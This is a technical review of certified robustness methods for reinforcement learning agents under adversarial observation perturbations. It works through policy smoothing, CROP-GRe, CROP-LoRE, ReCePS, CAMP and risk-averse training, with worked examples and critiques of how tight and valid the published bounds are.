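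Nobody can therefore prove a better bound from p, B and σ alone. A higher bound needs some further fact about the game, and the method uses none. Kumar and colleagues found that their certificate was useful for a single round of Pong but vacuous for a full game. In the worst-case game behind the formula, one perturbation can ruin every later reward. In real Pong, a lost round barely affects the next, because only the paddle positions and the ball's momentum carry over. An attacker who wants to spoil every round has to perturb each one, so the l2 budget it needs grows with the square root of the number of rounds. The certificate doesn't account for this. To certify the larger budget, σ would have to grow by the same factor, but a longer game doesn't make the agent tolerate more noise in each round.

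### From win chances to a mean return

Most tasks have more than two possible returns. If the return is a whole number that can't be negative, its mean equals the chance of scoring at least 1, plus the chance of scoring at least 2, and so on. The theorem gives a lower bound on each of those chances, and the sum of these bounds is a certified lower bound on the mean. For other returns, an integral over all thresholds replaces the sum.

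The confidence bounds must also hold for all thresholds at once. With m episodes, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that the true share of episodes above each threshold is simultaneously within √(ln(2/0.05)/(2m)) of the observed share. For 10,000 episodes, this margin is 0.0136.

The table works through an agent that can score 0, 1, 2 or 3, with invented shares.

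| Outcome | Observed share of noisy episodes | Proved, no attacker | Proved, B = σ | Proved, B = 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return of at least 1 | 0.990 | 0.976 | 0.838 | 0.494 |
| Return of at least 2 | 0.950 | 0.936 | 0.700 | 0.317 |
| Return of at least 3 | 0.700 | 0.686 | 0.304 | 0.065 |
| Mean return (the sum) | 2.64 | 2.60 | 1.84 | 0.88 |

The certified return falls fastest where the agent was least likely to succeed. At B = 2σ, the agent keeps about half of its chance of scoring once but less than a tenth of its chance of scoring three times.

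CartPole allows a sharper calculation because the mean return over 200 steps is the sum of the probabilities of surviving to each step. Kumar and colleagues bounded each probability separately with Clopper–Pearson at 99.975% confidence, so that all 200 bounds hold together with 95% confidence. In their experiments, this gave slightly better certificates than DKW.

### The ceiling that sampling sets

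If an agent wins all 10,000 noisy episodes, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on its win chance is 0.9997, which corresponds to a loss rate of about 3 in 10,000. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9997) is 3.43, the certified win chance falls to one half at B = 3.43σ, however good the agent is. With the DKW margin, the lower bound is 0.9864 and the certified win chance falls to one half at about 2.21σ. For σ = 0.2, these limits are budgets of 0.69 and 0.44.

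Suppose a CartPole agent survives all 200 steps in each of 10,000 noisy episodes. At B = 2σ, the step-by-step method certifies a mean return of about 175, while DKW certifies about 117 from the same episodes.

Running more episodes raises the ceiling slowly, because the normal curve's tail shrinks fast. Reaching 4σ with Clopper–Pearson takes about 95,000 wins without a loss, and reaching 5σ takes over 10 million. Kumar and colleagues timed a noisy Freeway episode at about 1.4 seconds on one graphics card. At that speed, 10,000 episodes take nearly 4 hours, 95,000 take a day and a half, and 10 million take more than five months.

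More noise also raises the ceiling, which is a multiple of σ. But it makes the agent perform worse, which lowers p, and at some point this loss outweighs the gain. That point depends on how much noise the agent can tolerate in the task.

### A per-step budget costs a factor of √H

CROP-GRe, the whole-episode method of Wu and colleagues, certifies the same kind of agent, with one noise draw per step. The attacker has a budget of ε per step, so over an episode of H steps the combined l2 length of the perturbations is at most √(ε² + ε² + …) = ε√H. The method certifies against all perturbations up to that length. For example, if an attacker can shift a CartPole observation by up to 0.01 at each of 200 steps, the combined length can reach about 0.14.

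The first version of CROP-GRe bounds the mean return. It uses the fact that averaging over noise makes the return change gradually as the perturbations grow, and it subtracts the largest possible change:

certified mean = mean of noisy returns − (Jmax − Jmin) × √(2/π) × ε√H / σ

Here Jmax and Jmin are the highest and lowest returns the game allows, and a small extra margin covers sampling error. On CartPole with returns from 0 to 200, ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the bound subtracts about 226, so even an agent that never drops the pole gets a certified mean return below zero. The constant √(2/π) is twice as large as necessary, but even with half that constant, the certified mean would be at most 87 out of 200. Wu and colleagues call the mean bound too loose for practical use.

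Their second version bounds a percentile of the return. To certify the p-th percentile under attack, it looks up a lower percentile of the returns without an attacker:

p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H / σ)

For the median, p is 0.5 and Φ⁻¹(p) is 0. With ε = 0.01, σ = 0.1 and H = 200, the shift is 1.41 and p′ is 0.079, so the certified median under attack is the 7.9th percentile of the returns with noise but no attack. After an allowance for sampling error, that is roughly the 742nd lowest of 10,000 returns. If that return is 150, at least half of all attacked episodes score 150 or more. This version doesn't need Jmax or Jmin, and the certified value is a return that the noisy agent earned in some episode.

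The table shows how the certified median changes as episodes get longer, with ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.1 throughout. The last column gives the smallest number of noisy episodes needed for the lowest observed return to be a certificate at 95% confidence.

| Steps H | Combined length ε√H | Percentile of clean noisy returns | Fewest episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.055 | 29.2 | 9 |
| 200 | 0.141 | 7.9 | 37 |
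| 500 | 0.224 | 1.3 | 235 |
| 1,000 | 0.316 | 0.08 | about 3,800 |
| 2,000 | 0.447 | 0.0004 | about 774,000 |

At 2,000 steps, certifying the median return takes too many episodes to be practical. Wu and colleagues report that 10,000 episodes of 500 steps usually took up to 3 hours. At that rate, the required 774,000 episodes of 2,000 steps would take more than five weeks, and the certified value would be only the worst return among them. With 10,000 episodes, no median can be certified beyond about 1,180 steps. At the 500 steps used for the Atari games, 10,000 episodes can certify a median only for per-step budgets up to about 0.15σ.

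The factor √H makes the certificate looser than it should be. The certificate covers every attacker whose perturbations have a combined length of up to ε√H, including one that puts the whole perturbation into a single step. The per-step limit allows only ε at each step, and this mismatch grows with the length of the episode.

CROP-GRe's percentile and mean bounds both hold against adaptive attackers, although Wu and colleagues exclude such attackers because their own proof fixes the noise for the whole episode in advance. Kumar and colleagues' policy smoothing theorem, which covers adaptive attackers, gives the same percentile formula for the same noisy agent when B = ε√H. The theorem also implies the mean bound.

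### Reweighting the episodes instead of counting them

*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) replaces the thresholds with an optimization problem. Without an attacker, every noisy episode in a large sample counts equally towards the mean return. An attack makes some episodes more likely and others less likely, which amounts to weighting them unequally. The attacker's budget limits how unequal the weights can be, and the certified return is the lowest weighted mean within that limit.

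An f-divergence measures how unequal the weights are. Let p be the distribution of episodes without the attack, let q be the distribution with it, and let q/p be the factor by which the attack multiplies an episode's probability. The divergence is

D(q‖p) = the average of f(q/p) over episodes drawn from p

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, so the divergence is zero if the attack changes nothing. Choosing f(x) = |x − 1|/2 gives the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that the attack moves from some episodes to others. The hockey-stick divergence counts only the probability that an episode gains beyond λ times its original amount, where λ is a setting the experimenter tunes.

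For Gaussian noise, a perturbation of length B causes a total variation distance of at most 2Φ(B/2σ) − 1, which is 0.383 at B = σ. In the game with a proved win chance of 0.967, the worst reweighting turns 0.383 of the probability from wins into losses and leaves 0.584. (*ReCePS* prints the limit as 2Φ(B/2σ² − 1), which would let an attacker with no budget move 32% of the probability. Li and colleagues print the form used here.)

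Searching through every possible reweighting is hopeless, but a standard duality result turns the search into one over two numbers, η and ν:

maximize ν × [η − the average of f\*(η + D − J/ν)], with ν > 0

Here J is an episode's return, D is the divergence limit and f\* is the convex conjugate of f. Any choice of η and ν gives a valid lower bound, but some choices give a higher one. So Mu and colleagues use 1,000 episodes to find a good pair, then compute its bound from 10,000 fresh episodes. The bound includes a Hoeffding margin for sampling error and holds with 99% confidence. The same approach extends to an attacker who changes the agent's actions.

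*ReCePS* assumes without proof that the worst attacker strikes at the first step, an assumption it takes from Kumar and colleagues "to simplify the analysis". The result still holds for l2 budgets, because bounding the total variation or hockey-stick divergence limits how much the probability of any event can change, and the policy smoothing theorem bounds that change for every event and every adaptive attacker.

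Mu and colleagues argue that the bound from their optimization is always at least as high as the threshold bound, and they report tighter l2 certificates than policy smoothing in their experiments. With unlimited episodes and fine enough thresholds, however, the optimization can't give a higher bound. In a version of the one-step game where the return falls steadily as the first entry of the noisy observation rises, a single perturbation of length B lowers the chance of passing each threshold by exactly the amount in the theorem. The mean that the threshold method certifies is then the true mean under attack. A valid method that sees only the clean returns, σ and B can't certify more, because it would be wrong in that game. *ReCePS* can therefore gain only through a smaller sampling margin or because the thresholds it is compared with are too coarse. The statistical gain from a smaller margin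 is still useful, as the two CartPole figures of 175 and 117 showed.

The optimization also has a side condition that involves the lowest return, and the bound is valid only if this is the lowest return the game allows. If a program uses the lowest return in its sample instead, a CartPole agent that survived all 200 steps in every sampled episode gets a certified return of 200 for any budget, because the sample contains no bad episode to give more weight to.

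Mu and colleagues also use total variation to certify l1 budgets. The l2 norm of a sequence of perturbations is never larger than its l1 norm, so the policy smoothing theorem already covers an attacker with an l1 budget of the same size. In the example, at B = σ, the theorem certifies a win chance of at least 0.80, while total variation certifies at least 0.584.

### Certifying a risk-averse score

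A mean return can hide rare disasters. Li and colleagues extend *ReCePS* to exponential utility, which marks an agent down for unreliable returns:

U = (1/β) × log(the average of exp(β × return)), with β < 0

For small β, this utility is roughly the mean return plus β/2 times the variance, and since β is negative, higher variance lowers it. Suppose an agent scores 100 in 90% of episodes and 0 in the rest (invented figures). Its mean return is 90, but its utility is about 75 with β = −0.02 and about 45 with β = −0.05. An agent that always scores 90 has a utility of 90 for every β.

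The certificate comes from the same two-number optimization, with exp(β × return) in place of the return. The attacker now tries to maximize the average of exp(β × return), which favours reweightings that put more probability on the very worst episodes. A final step converts the result back to the scale of returns.

The threshold method could also certify this score, since utility depends only on the distribution of returns. For the agent that scores 100 or 0, the theorem lowers the probability of scoring 100 from 90% to 61% at B = σ. Ignoring sampling error, the certified mean is then 61 and the certified utility at β = −0.02 is about 38. The mean is 29 points lower than without an attack, and the utility is 37 points lower.

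Li and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker perturbs only the initial state, arguing that an early perturbation affects everything after it. This argument makes the assumption plausible for some games but doesn't prove it, since a late perturbation at a critical moment can do more harm. For lp budgets with p between 1 and 2, the policy smoothing theorem again provides the missing proof, because the l2 length of the perturbations can't exceed the budget.

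For p above 2 the assumption fails. The guarantee from Gaussian noise depends on the l2 length of the perturbation, and under these norms an attacker gets more l2 length from the same budget by spreading it across steps. With p = 4 and 200 steps, equal perturbations at every step have a combined l2 length about 3.8 times as large as using the whole budget at the first step. A certificate that considers only the first step doesn't cover that attack. The method is presented as covering every finite p, but the certified bounds that Li and colleagues plot for Lunar Lander are for l1 and l2 budgets, where the problem doesn't arise.

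### The certificate belongs to the noisy agent

All these certificates apply only to an agent that adds noise with the stated σ at every step. Suppose a network makes a fatal move only when one entry of its observation is within a billionth of 0.3. With σ = 0.2, the noise puts the entry there at most about four times in a billion steps, so the noisy agent can have an excellent certificate. Without noise, an attacker who can move the entry to exactly 0.3 can always cause the fatal move.

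An agent that averages its Q-values over many noisy copies of the observation, as CROP-LoAct does, may choose actions that a single noisy draw would rarely produce, so a certified return computed from single-draw episodes does not apply to it. One trained network can therefore be run as three different agents, and each needs its own certificate.

Small changes to the noise can also invalidate the formula. One such change is to discard a noisy observation and draw again when it is physically impossible or leaves the network unsure what to do. Khilji and colleagues show the problem in a one-dimensional classifier with σ = 1 that keeps a noisy draw only if the network is more than 90% confident. At a point 0.1 from the decision boundary, 57.6% of the remaining draws favour one label. The standard formula gives a certified radius of 0.19 for that share, but the label flips after a shift of 0.1.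 The theorem applies to the share of all draws, and the filter discards a different proportion of them as the input moves.

Clipping a noisy pixel to the range from 0 to 1 after the draw keeps the certificate valid, because the clipping rule is the same whether or not an attacker moved the input. For a single noisy input, Khilji and colleagues prove that redrawing also keeps it valid if the accepted values form a convex set, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. A fixed range for each entry is convex, but the set of draws on which a network is confident usually isn't.

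## What certified returns have agents with added noise reached?

Researchers report certified returns as curves, one for each noise level σ. Each curve gives the minimum return the agent is proved to earn at a given attack budget. It starts just below the noisy agent's return with no attacker and falls as the budget grows.

### How σ shapes a curve

More noise lowers the start of the curve but makes it fall more slowly. The table shows this effect on a pass-or-fail task, such as Mountain Car scored 1 or 0. The three agents' success rates in noisy episodes (99%, 90% and 60%) are invented. The other rows are calculated from these rates with the policy smoothing formula, ignoring sampling error.

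| Total budget B | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 90% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 91% | 78% | 52% |
| 0.4 | 63% | 61% | 44% |
| 0.6 | 25% | 41% | 36% |
| 0.8 | 5% | 24% | 29% |
| 1.0 | 0.4% | 11% | 23% |

The agent with the least noise has the best certificate up to a budget of 0.42, the middle one from there to 0.69, and the noisiest one beyond that. The best σ therefore depends on how strong an attack the agent should withstand. Guarding against strong attacks also hurts performance when there is no attack. In the top row, the agent with σ = 1.0 fails four times in ten without being attacked.

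How fast the top row drops depends on the task. A CartPole episode ends when the pole leans 12 degrees, or 0.21 radians, the unit used in the observation. With σ = 0.2, the noise on the angle is typically about that large. The agent can still balance the pole, presumably because it also observes the two velocities, and an agent that receives five frames can average out some of the noise.

The running times that Kumar and colleagues report give a rough idea of how much added noise hurts performance. A CartPole episode with noise took 0.20 seconds at their smallest σ and 0.13 seconds at their largest. Since the episode stops when the pole falls, the noisier agent probably survived about a third fewer steps. On Mountain Car the time rose from 0.67 to 0.91 seconds, which suggests that the car took longer to reach the goal or ran out of time more often.

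### Policy smoothing on four tasks

Kumar and colleagues published the first curves for a total budget at ICLR 2022. Each curve uses 10,000 noisy episodes and holds at 95% confidence. DQN agents played CartPole, one-round Pong and 250-step Freeway in hard mode, and a DDPG agent played Mountain Car. The CartPole and Mountain Car agents received the last five frames at once.

The strongest results are on CartPole and one-round Pong, where the smoothed agent's guaranteed return under any attack was higher than an undefended agent's return under one practical attack. Kumar and colleagues do not claim this for Freeway or Mountain Car.

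Using five frames had a drawback on CartPole, where a single observation already contains the full state. An undefended agent with five frames was much easier to attack than one with a single frame, probably because its network takes 20 numbers instead of four, which gives the attacker more inputs to perturb. The undefended five-frame agent is therefore a weak baseline. The smoothed single-frame agent still beat its own undefended version, a stronger baseline, but only at large perturbation sizes.

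The sampling ceiling limits all of these CartPole curves. For an agent that never drops the pole in 10,000 noisy episodes, the certified return with σ = 0.2 is 197 at a budget of 0.2, 175 at 0.4, 112 at 0.6, 39 at 0.8 and 6 at 1.0, so no agent with σ = 0.2 can have a useful certificate at a budget of 1.0. With σ = 0.4, the certified returns at the same budgets are 199, 197, 190, 175 and 148. Kumar and colleagues also tested σ = 0.6 and 0.8 on this task.

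With a budget of 0.2, an attacker can either change the observed pole angle at one step by nearly the maximum lean allowed, or shift the observation by 0.014 at each of 200 steps. With a budget of 1.0, the attacker can shift it by 0.07 at each of 200 steps.

Extending a curve to more budgets takes almost no extra computation, because the formula reuses the same episodes. A new σ takes much more, because the agent has to be trained again. CartPole took about a quarter of an hour to train and up to 33 minutes to certify. On Freeway, one training run took 14 hours. Because training was unstable, Kumar and colleagues trained each model five times and kept the one that did best in validation. That comes to about 70 hours of training for one σ, plus nearly four hours of noisy episodes for the certificate.

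### Why the bound collapses on a full game of Pong

On a full game of Pong, the smoothed agent's proved return was no longer above what the undefended agent kept under attack. A calculation for an ideal agent shows how much of this is due to the worst-case game behind the formula, in which one perturbation can ruin every later reward. If an agent won all 10,000 noisy games 21–0, its certified return under the DKW inequality, which Kumar and colleagues used for the full game, would be 16 at a budget of σ, 3.5 at 2σ and −12 at 3σ. The sharper Clopper–Pearson bound would give 7 at 3σ.

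If the rounds were independent and the agent won each one with probability 0.9997, the figure that 10,000 wins out of 10,000 support, an attacker with a total budget of 3σ would do the most damage by using it all on one round. This could lower the agent's chance of winning that round to about two thirds and its expected return from 21 to about 20.7.

The gap between 7 and 20.7 is due entirely to what the proof assumes about the game. In the real game, one round has little effect on the next, so the true worst case is probably much closer to 20.7, but proving that would require a bound on the size of that effect.

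Multiplying the one-round certificate by 21 doesn't certify a full game either. The certificate covers a round that starts the way a fresh game does, but later rounds start with the paddles wherever the previous round left them.

### Median returns under a per-step budget

Wu and colleagues used CROP-GRe to certify their nine kinds of agent on Freeway and Pong, and the median bound was much tighter than the mean bound. For episodes of 500 steps, the mean bound falls to the lowest possible return at a per-step budget of 0.056σ, even for an agent that always earns the maximum. The median bound can stay above that minimum up to about 0.15σ, so the largest certifiable budget grows with σ.

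The limit therefore depends heavily on how much noise a game tolerates. Pong agents did best with a σ of at most 0.03, which puts the limit at a per-step l2 budget of 0.0045 or less. Shifting every pixel by 1/255, as in the bound-propagation tests, gives an l2 length of 0.33, more than 70 times that budget. Freeway agents still played well at σ = 1.0, where the limit would be 0.15, a little under half of 0.33. Wu and colleagues conclude that Freeway is the more stable game, since every method they tested had much higher certified robustness on it than on Pong.

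RADIAL did best on Freeway, as it had for single actions. On Pong, the two versions of SA-DQN did best, though each reached its best result at a different σ.

On Freeway, a larger σ did as little for the certified returns of agents trained on Gaussian noise as it had for their radii, although Kumar and colleagues relied on this kind of training for policy smoothing. The noise levels in training and use may not have matched, which lowers the return according to *CAMP in the Odyssey*. If so, agents trained on noise need a new training run for every σ, whereas a RADIAL agent may not.

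### How much did ReCePS gain?

In *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning*, the conference version of the *ReCePS* paper, Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2024) claim tighter bounds and better efficiency than earlier methods. Their main comparison with policy smoothing tests both methods on CartPole and Freeway, with l2 budgets and 99% confidence.

The *ReCePS* curves were higher at larger budgets, most visibly on Freeway, but the advantage shrank as σ grew. Mu and colleagues suggest that more noise makes the returns vary more, so sample averages become less accurate.

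An error in the bound could produce the same pattern. If the program checks the optimization's side condition only against sampled returns, as the published algorithm seems to do, the bound can come out too high. The error would be largest at big budgets, where the attacker should be able to make bad episodes common. It would shrink with more noise, because the sample would then contain bad episodes too. A smaller sampling margin could also account for part of the gain, and the published curves don't show how much each contributes. A simple test would be to rerun the method with the lowest possible return (zero on both tasks) in the side condition and see how much of the gain remains.

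Once the episodes have been run, *ReCePS* took 0.016 seconds per budget on CartPole, compared with 0.039 for policy smoothing, and both methods took 0.03 seconds on Freeway. On CartPole, this saves about one second for a curve with 50 budgets. However, *ReCePS* needs 1,000 extra tuning episodes, which would take two to three minutes at the speeds that Kumar and colleagues measured on CartPole, so it is slower overall.

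With l1 budgets, Mu and colleagues found the same trade-off as in the first table. Raising σ made the agents more robust up to a point, after which the return fell.

### CAMP: training for a wider gap

Better statistics can only recover the certified return lost to sampling error, so raising a curve substantially requires an agent that plays better under noise. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (USENIX Security, August 2025) trains agents for this purpose and, according to its abstract, achieves up to twice the certified return of the baselines. CAMP stands for "certified-radius-maximizing policy".

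The radius for a single action grows with the gap between the two highest smoothed Q-values, so CAMP adds a penalty during training whenever the top action's lead is too small:

penalty = λ × max(0, η − (Q of the top action − Q of the runner-up))

Here η is the target lead and λ is the weight of the penalty. For each training batch, CAMP sets η to the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values in that batch, so most states will fall short of the target.

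Adding this penalty to ordinary Q-learning makes training unstable. A DQN learns by moving its estimate of an action's value towards the reward it received plus its highest estimate for the next state. If the penalty inflates the highest estimate in one state, that error enters the target for the state before it and spreads to earlier states. The agent ends up with Q-values that are far too high and a poor policy.

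CAMP gets around this with two networks.

1. A reference network learns by ordinary Q-learning on noisy observations. The penalty never touches it, so its Q-values stay realistic.
2. The primary network, the one that will play, doesn't learn from rewards directly. It learns to imitate the reference network's preferences among actions, and it also receives the gap penalty.
3. The penalty is meant to apply only where the reference network agrees that the primary network's top action beats its runner-up. Otherwise training could widen the lead of a wrong move.

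To compare preferences, CAMP converts each network's Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between those values. The imitation loss is the cross-entropy between the two sets of probabilities, which is lowest when they agree.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two losses conflict. Suppose the reference network gives two actions Q-values of 5.0 and 4.6, which softmax turns into probabilities of 60% and 40%. The primary network starts with the same values, η is 2 and λ is 1. The gap penalty is then 1.6 and the imitation loss is 0.67. If the gap between the primary network's Q-values widens to 2, its probabilities become 88% and 12%. The imitation loss rises to 0.93 but the penalty falls to zero, so the total drops from 2.27 to 0.93 and training will widen the gap. With λ at 0.1, training would widen it only to about 0.84.

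On CartPole and Highway, the two networks train at the same time, taking turns in the environment and storing their experience separately. This was less stable on the Atari games, so there the reference network trains first, for 10 million steps. The primary network then starts as a copy of it and trains for another million steps while the reference network stays fixed.

The link between a wide gap and a high certified return is a heuristic. The theorem that motivates it concerns the Q-values of an optimal policy, which no trained network has. Multiplying all Q-values by ten would also widen every gap without changing any decision. The certificates remain valid because they come from applying the policy smoothing theorem to 10,000 noisy episodes, and that theorem holds however the agent was trained.

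The evidence that CAMP widens the gap is weak. *CAMP in the Odyssey* reports the smallest gap seen during 10,000 episodes of CartPole, which was zero for the baseline agents and a few CAMP agents, and at most 0.0002 for the other CAMP agents. The smallest of up to two million gaps will be close to zero for almost any agent, because both moves are nearly always equally good at some moment. The average gap would have been more informative.

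### What CAMP achieved on each task

The paper compares CAMP with plain training on Gaussian noise (the method of Kumar and colleagues) and, on the smaller tasks, also with NoisyNet. All agents went through the same certification. In the table, σ and the budgets for the Atari games are on a scale where pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, and training times are in GPU hours.

| Task | σ tested | Budgets where CAMP's gain was clearest | Training, noise only | Training, CAMP |
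|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, one frame | 0.2 to 1.0 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| CartPole, five frames | 0.2 to 1.0 | 0.2 to 1.0 (with σ = 0.4) | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| Highway | 0.4 to 2.0 | large gains at every σ | 7.00 | 13.78 |
| Pong, one round | 0.05 and 0.1 | 0.04 to 0.25 | 12.73 | 27.91 |
| Freeway | 0.05 and 0.1 | 0.15 to 0.40 | 14.60 | 29.75 |
| Bank Heist | 0.05 and 0.1 | 0 to 0.30 | 19.63 | 20.11 |

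The headline result is that CAMP doubled the certified return on five-frame CartPole with σ = 0.4 at budgets from 0.2 to 1.0. This doubling is more impressive at smaller budgets. For a simplified agent that either drops the pole at once or survives all 200 steps, doubling the certified return from 20 to 40 at a budget of 1.0 requires raising the success rate under noise from 89% to 95%. At a budget of 0.2, doubling it from 80 to 160 requires raising the success rate from 60% to 91%.

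A CartPole return can't exceed 200, so the doubling means that the agent trained on noise alone must have had a certified return of 100 or less at a budget of 0.2, which is weak given the sampling ceiling of 199. The learning rate may have contributed, since for five frames it was half the rate that Kumar and colleagues had used. Part of the gain at this σ may therefore come from the baseline being poorly trained, although CAMP also did better at every other σ and with a single frame.

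NoisyNet did worse than plain noise training throughout, and with one frame and σ = 0.2 it got no useful certificate at all.

On the Atari games, CAMP was consistently ahead, but by a smaller margin. Some of these gains are also on very small returns. Without noise, both the CAMP agent and the baseline scored 4.00 on Freeway. An agent that scored 4 in every noisy episode with σ = 0.1 would have a certified return, at 95% confidence, of about 3.0 at a budget of 0.15 and about 0.15 at a budget of 0.40, so at the larger budgets in the table, the agents being compared have almost no guarantee left.

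The budgets are small for images. A total budget of 0.25 spread evenly over a 100-frame round of Pong shifts each pixel by less than a tenth of one brightness level out of 255.

CAMP roughly doubles the training time, except on Bank Heist, where the difference was negligible. It is not very sensitive to λ. Values from 0.5 to 16 gave similar CartPole curves, with worse results mainly when a small λ was combined with heavy noise or a large λ with light noise. CAMP also has little effect on agents that train without noise, although the five-frame CartPole agent averaged 195.8 against 199.5 for the baseline. The method works only for discrete actions, so it cannot be used on the continuous version of Mountain Car or the walking robots.

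The training curves help explain CAMP's certified gains. Without noise, CAMP learned CartPole as fast as the baseline or slightly slower, but with noise it learned faster and reached higher returns. Those higher returns raise the start of the certified curve, which lifts the rest of it.

### Training an agent to avoid risk

In 2026, Li and colleagues trained agents to maximize exponential utility instead of the mean return. They used one value of β in training and another in certification (a more negative β means more caution), which let them ask whether a cautious agent also has a better certificate for its ordinary mean return.

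On Lunar Lander with σ = 0.05, the certified bounds rose as the training β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. The pattern was the same for certificates of mean return and of utility with β at −0.2, −0.4 or −0.6, under both l1 and l2 budgets. CartPole with σ = 0.2 showed similar trends. All the certificates have 99% confidence.

A toy problem in the same study suggests why caution helps. A machine's condition runs from 0 (new) to 10 (worn out). Repairing it costs 2, but once it passes condition 9, a repair is compulsory and costs 5. The best policy is to repair above some threshold, and a cautious agent sets the threshold lower. Suppose the machine's true condition is 8.6 and an attacker reports 7.9. An agent with a threshold of 8 leaves the machine alone and risks the expensive repair, while an agent with a threshold of 6 repairs it. An agent that is too cautious repairs a nearly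 new machine, and the needless repairs cost more than they save. The certified bounds fell at −0.8 in this problem too.

The value β = −0.7 cannot be reused without accounting for the scale of the rewards, because utility depends on β multiplied by the return. Li and colleagues rescaled the rewards on all their tasks so that the exponentials would not vanish. On a task whose rewards are ten times larger, the same degree of caution would need a β one-tenth the size.

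The Lunar Lander budgets are a bigger problem because they run up to 1, which is 20σ. With 10,000 flawless episodes, the certified mean at a budget of 0.25 could be at most about 5% of the way from the worst possible return to the best. At 0.5, even a billion flawless episodes would not give a useful bound. Li and colleagues report that risk-averse training helps most at larger budgets, but on this task a valid certificate can show a gain only in the lowest quarter of the budget range. If the curves still differ beyond that, the likely cause is the same suspected flaw as in *ReCePS*. On CartPole, a budget of 1 is only 5σ, so the certificates are meaningful over more of the range.

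Li and colleagues say that, to the best of their knowledge, their work is the first to try to improve certificates for reinforcement learning policies instead of only computing them. *CAMP in the Odyssey* had done this a year earlier, but their reference list doesn't include it, so no direct comparison of the two methods exists, although both have CartPole results at σ = 0.2. Nothing obvious prevents combining them, since the risk-averse objective could be used to train CAMP's reference network while the gap penalty is applied to the primary one.

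## Can the worst-case return be bounded without adding noise?

Adding noise makes an agent perform worse, and the proof has to allow for a worst-case game that may look nothing like the real one. The worst-case return can be bounded without noise by working out every action an attacker could make the agent take and finding the episode with the lowest return. This is difficult because there are so many possible episodes.

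With m possible actions at each of n uncertified steps, an agent can follow up to mⁿ trajectories. Zhang and colleagues certified 47.5% of their agent's actions in Road Runner. At that rate, 200 steps would include 105 uncertified ones, and two possible actions at each would allow up to about 4 × 10³¹ trajectories.

A search for the worst-case return may need to explore far fewer action sequences than the total possible. It can skip sequences that end in a state it has already explored, which are common, and the many branches that can't produce a new lowest return.

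An invented three-step game shows how. The agent starts by choosing route A or route B, and it prefers A.

| What happens | Rewards | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Route A, no attack | 1, 2, 2 | 5 |
| Route A, then a wrong move at step 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Route B | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |

An attacker needs a per-step budget of 0.02 to push the agent onto route B, and 0.03 to cause the wrong move on route A. The worst-case return is therefore 5 for budgets below 0.02, 3 for budgets from 0.02 to 0.03, and 1 for budgets above 0.03.

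### Searching in order of budget

CROP-LoRE, a search method from Wu and colleagues, computes this kind of staircase for a real game. It still uses some noise, because it certifies the same agent as CROP-LoAct, and that agent averages its Q-values over many noisy copies of each observation.

CROP-LoRE extends the certified radius from the best action to the others:

rₖ = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(pₖ₊₁))

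Here p₁ is the rescaled average Q-value of the best action, and pₖ₊₁ is that of the action ranked k + 1. With a budget below rₖ, the attacker can only make the agent take one of its k best actions. For example, if three actions have values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 and σ is 0.1, the second-best action becomes possible at a budget of 0.013 and the worst at 0.025.

The search runs as follows.

1. Play the episode without an attacker. Its return is the certified return for a budget of zero. At each state along the way, put every alternative action in a queue, sorted by the budget it needs.
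2. Take the alternative with the smallest budget from the queue. Nothing can change before the attacker has that much.
3. Play that alternative from the state where it came up, and follow every action that is now possible until each branch ends. Alternatives that still need a larger budget go into the queue.
4. Record the lowest return found so far. It is the certified return up to the next budget in the queue.
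5. Repeat until the queue is empty or the budget reaches a preset limit.

In the three-step game, the clean episode has a return of 5 and puts route B (0.02) and the wrong move (0.03) in the queue. Route B comes out first and lowers the minimum to 3, and the wrong move then lowers it to 1.

The search can stop at that point because every route earns 1 on its first step and later rewards are never negative. In general, the search prunes a branch as soon as its return so far matches the lowest return recorded. The branch can still be ignored at larger budgets because the recorded minimum can only fall. The search also stores the states it has already explored.

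Pruning fails if rewards can be negative, because a branch that looks good may still lose points later. Wu and colleagues therefore changed the scoring so that losing a ball is no longer penalized. (They describe this as a change to Freeway, but the game with a ball is Pong.) Under the new scoring, an agent that loses every rally gets the same return as one that neither wins nor loses any.

Pruning also does little when rewards come at every step. On CartPole, a branch's total reward reaches the lowest return found so far only near the branch's end, so the search has to follow almost every branch, and Wu and colleagues stop it after 10 steps. An agent that always pushes the cart the same way usually keeps the pole up for eight to ten steps, so this test hardly separates good agents from useless ones.

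The environment has to be deterministic, meaning that the same action from the same state always has the same result. Otherwise, playing a branch once wouldn't rule out other outcomes. On Atari, each certificate therefore covers one starting state with one random seed. The search requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state, but not the game's equations.

### How this differs from smoothing a whole episode

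CROP-GRe and policy smoothing smooth a whole episode, using one noisy copy of the observation per decision, and bound the mean or a percentile of the return. CROP-LoRE bounds the lowest return, and its guarantee covers each step separately, so the perturbation budget doesn't have to be divided by the square root of the episode's length.

With σ = 0.75 and 200-step episodes, sampling 10,000 episodes can certify a median return only for per-step budgets up to about 0.18, whereas CROP-LoRE certified a return of 2 on Freeway at a budget of 1.2.

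The method requires a lot of computation. Averaging over 10,000 copies took Wu and colleagues between 2 and 9 seconds per state, and the deployed agent has to do it for every decision. A complete search took from a few hours to five days. At those speeds, a search can process between 48,000 and 216,000 states in five days, while a full tree of 16 successive two-way choices has 131,071. The worst-case running time is exponential, and Wu and colleagues advise against using the method with many actions or long episodes.

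The confidence level is also a problem. Each state's certificate has a 5% chance of error, and Wu and colleagues give the confidence of the whole search as 0.95ᴺ, where N is the number of states at which the attacker may act. They argue that N is small because real attackers can usually perturb only a few steps. But their threat model allows an attack at every step, and over 200 states the confidence is less than 0.01%.

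The true error rate is probably far lower, since Hoeffding's inequality is conservative. The correction is also small. Holding the whole search to 95% confidence would widen the sampling margin from about 0.012 to 0.020 on the 0-to-1 scale for 200 states, and to 0.027 for 100,000 states.

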